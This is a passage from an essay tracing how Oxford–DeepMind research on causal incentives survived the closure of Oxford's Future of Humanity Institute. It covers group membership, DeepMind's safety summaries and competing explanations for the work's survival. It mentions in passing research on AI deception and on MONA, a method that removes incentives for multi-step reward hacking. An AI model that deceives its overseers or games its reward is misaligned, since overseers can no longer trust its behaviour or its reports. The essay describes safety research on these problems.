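In July 2023, about nine months before the closure, Carey and colleagues listed thirteen members of the working group at their conference tutorial. Five were at Oxford (Carey, Hammond, Fox, Shreshth Malik and David Hyland), two at Google DeepMind (Everitt and Jonathan Richens) and two at Imperial College London (Matt MacDermott and Francis Rhys Ward). The other four were at King's College London, University College London, New York University and the University of Barcelona. Most members were already outside Oxford, so closing FHI could not disband the group.

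Carey finished an Oxford doctoral thesis on incentives in 2024 and published the paper on agents that forget the same year, with Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans but no DeepMind co-author. By 2024 Fox was dividing time between Oxford and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Hammond had moved to the Cooperative AI Foundation by April 2026 and was still working on causal games, now with two researchers in Copenhagen. MacDermott and Ward were still publishing from Imperial in 2024, and in 2025 Ward co-wrote the paper on players who misunderstand the game they are in.

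Sebastian Farquhar is the clearest example of someone who carried ideas from the joint work into DeepMind's own research. Farquhar had posts at both Oxford and DeepMind in 2022, and later led the company's work on MONA, the training method that removes incentives over later steps. The closure did not cause this move, since Farquhar was already at DeepMind two years earlier. Armstrong, whose paper with Laurent Orseau began the collaboration, instead co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI.

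No other Oxford author in the table appears on a DeepMind paper from 2025, and the company did not hire the Oxford half of the group as a whole.

### Two summaries from DeepMind

Since FHI closed, DeepMind's main team for research on existential risk from AI has published two summaries of its work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes three "big bets". The first was amplified oversight, or helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The second was frontier safety, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and the company's rules for responding to them. The third was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

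Causal research had its own section, "Causal Alignment", and was not one of the bets. Shah and colleagues describe it there as long-running research into how "understanding causal incentives can contribute to designing safe AI systems". They highlight the method for discovering agents and the theorem that robust agents learn causal world models. They also say the work informed safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as supervising each step of a process, and could help in designing tests of whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods. Elsewhere in the summary, they credit the working group as an outside partner on much of this research, including the papers on intention and deception.

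In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar cut the section from eight sentences to four and place it near the end. The stated aim is now to understand agency more deeply, particularly what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They cite the work on measuring goal-directedness in language models and the theorem that general agents contain world models. They hope that these will develop into a theory of "behavioural interpretability" and into tools for AI agents. The section does not mention incentives or the working group.

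The 2026 summary places incentive design under amplified oversight. Shah and Farquhar include MONA there and describe its main benefit as "removing the incentive for multi-step reward hacks". So the idea that began with recommender systems and path-specific objectives has become one method within a larger programme, while the name "causal" is still used for the research on agency.

This change began before FHI closed. DeepMind released *Discovering Agents* in August 2022. At the July 2023 tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt spent one part on what an agent is, and cited a forthcoming paper by Richens and Everitt for the theorem on robust agents. Their closing questions included how to recognise agents and how to measure agency. Two of the three presenters were at Oxford, so researchers at both Oxford and DeepMind were already moving in this direction.

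DeepMind's own priorities seem to better explain the smaller space. Shah and Farquhar write that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". It used to prefer conceptual approaches that might apply to much more powerful systems, and it avoided the everyday problems of the company's Gemini models. It now works on those models directly, assuming that they resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research. Most causal incentive analysis is conceptual work of the older kind. However, the number of sentences is only a rough guide to the number of people working on a topic, and managers write such summaries partly to attract recruits.

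### Five explanations for the survival

There are at least five possible reasons why the work outlived FHI, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect after 2020 |
|---|---|
| Joint authorship | Either side can continue alone, using ideas that both developed, and former co-authors keep writing together |
| DeepMind salaries | Work continues where the company pays for it, and moves towards the company's needs |
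| Oxford authors housed outside FHI | Oxford's output survives both the freeze and the closure |
| One persistent champion, Everitt | Papers follow Everitt, whoever the co-authors are |
| Published theorems and software | People with no tie to either institution take up the work |

Six joint papers in three years is a good record for a group whose institute could hardly hire. Support from Oxford's other departments would explain it if several authors were students admitted by those departments and paid by a research council. But in that case Oxford co-authorship should have continued after 2024, and it mostly didn't.

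The closure may not have caused that drop directly, since Carey's doctorate ended in the year that FHI closed. A healthy institute would have brought in the next set of students. Before the freeze, FHI had doctoral scholarships, a summer programme for undergraduates and a scheme for junior researchers, all of which brought new people to its topics. On this account, the freeze reduced the work gradually, because the existing authors kept publishing until they finished and nobody at Oxford took their place. The dates fit, though they would look much the same if the students had moved on to other interests.

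The Causal Incentives Working Group lists twenty papers from 2019 to early 2024, and Everitt is an author of eighteen. Carey co-wrote eight, all with Everitt. Nine of Everitt's eighteen don't include Carey, Hammond or Fox as co-authors. Of the two papers without Everitt, one is on games with forgetful players, by Fox, MacDermott, Hammond and others, and the other is on a causal definition of harm, by Richens and two colleagues. The list somewhat overstates Everitt's role, because the group selected the papers itself and Everitt is its contact for newcomers. But the pattern continues in later work, as Everitt co-wrote both DeepMind theorem papers of 2025 and the study that measured goal-directedness in language models.

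Everitt had also begun this work before Carey became a co-author. The 2019 preprint and the paper on reward tampering had no Oxford authors, so by then DeepMind already had influence diagrams, a test for the value of information and a major application. If Carey and Everitt had never met, some version of this research would probably still exist at DeepMind.

Everitt also needed his employer's support, and he had allies at DeepMind. Shane Legg, a co-author of both early preprints and of *Agent Incentives*, was the safety team's executive sponsor in 2024. Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, had commented on *Human Control*. It is therefore hard to tell Everitt's persistence apart from DeepMind's money as a reason the work continued. The best evidence that money alone isn't enough is that the team moved away from other research that the company had paid salaries for. By 2024 it had decided to stop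 investing in research on how neural networks learn during training. By 2026, after mainly negative results, it had moved most of its interpretability work away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts. The causal work was never one of the team's big bets, but it continued after this shift away from sparse autoencoders, which had been central to one of them.

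The table includes only one Oxford and DeepMind collaboration after 2023, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, whose authors include Fox and Everitt. The shared ideas lasted better than the joint authorship. The preprint that Carey co-led in 2020 introduced the instrumental control incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built path-specific objectives on that concept in 2022. Farquhar's team used the concept again in 2025 to explain why MONA should work, and Shah and Farquhar still list MONA among the team's methods. At each step, at least one person who carried the idea forward had worked on the earlier paper or discussed it with its authors.

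So joint authorship seems to partly explain which work DeepMind continued, but it explains much less about why DeepMind continued any of it. Even the partial explanation is limited, because the DeepMind researchers who worked on the 2019 preprint had already seen part of the problem that this concept solved, and they might have worked out the definition without Carey.

The fifth explanation has some support, but there are few independent users. The KAIST researchers who built on the group's PyCID software had no evident tie to either institution, but they made little use of the theory. Other apparent outsiders had closer ties to the group. Sebastian Benthall, who adapted the models to economics in 2026, was on the working group's member list in 2023. The Copenhagen researchers wrote with Hammond. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues could already point to studies by Koen Holtman and by Michael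 Cohen's group that used the new diagrams, but Holtman and Cohen had both commented on the draft of *Agent Incentives*.

Almost everyone who has extended the theory since 2021 had worked with the people who developed it, or at least knew them. Most academic ideas spread this way, but it means that publishing the theorems was not enough to keep the subject going.

### From one host to another

The two 2025 papers that extended the theory of agents and the one on MONA came entirely from Google DeepMind. The same three people, Richens, Bellot and Everitt, worked on both theory papers. FHI's history shows how much a host can harm a research group by refusing to let it hire. A company could do the same harm to the causal work by giving three people other tasks, and in less than the four years it took at FHI.

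Some of it will probably survive even that. Causal games now have a base outside both institutions, in Copenhagen and at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Arghal and colleagues took up the study of goal-directedness in 2026 without a co-author at either DeepMind or Oxford. DeepMind's team also says it has advised more than seventy outside projects in two years, which may bring in new people.

Work on the theorems about what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour is more at risk, because the people who proved them work for one employer, which has said that it wants research it can use in its products. Oxford used to support the subject too, with different funders and no product to serve, and students there could spend years on a question such as when a forgetful agent benefits from an observation. The 2024 paper that took that question furthest had no DeepMind authors.

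The work already depended partly on DeepMind before the institute closed. Without Everitt, there would have been few joint papers even in the best years, and DeepMind helped to fund some of the Oxford authors. Since 2024, there has no longer been a second institution to support the work if DeepMind loses interest.

### The limits of one case

Studying this line of work because it survived introduces selection bias. According to FHI's closing statement, leading AI labs, government agencies and non-profit organisations now pursue topics that FHI once studied almost alone. The statement is not a neutral source, but Ough gives supporting examples, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which became independent of FHI. If many of FHI's subjects survived by different routes, co-authors at a company can't have been necessary for survival. To judge whether they helped, we would need to know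 how often subjects without such co-authors died out, and nobody has counted.

The five explanations also involve the same few people. Everitt was a joint author, the champion and a DeepMind employee. Carey and Hammond belonged both to FHI and to other parts of Oxford. No event removed only one of these factors. The timing doesn't help separate the explanations either, because within about a year and a half DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Carey's doctorate ended, language models became the focus of much AI safety research, and FHI closed.

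A comparison within FHI would be more informative. FHI's list of key publications includes AI safety papers with and without authors at companies, most of them from before the freeze. Someone could follow each paper's subject to 2026 and check who was still publishing on it, who employed them, and whether they included any of the original authors. Kulveit's forecasts would belong in the same study because the project had a willing funder and still could not grow.
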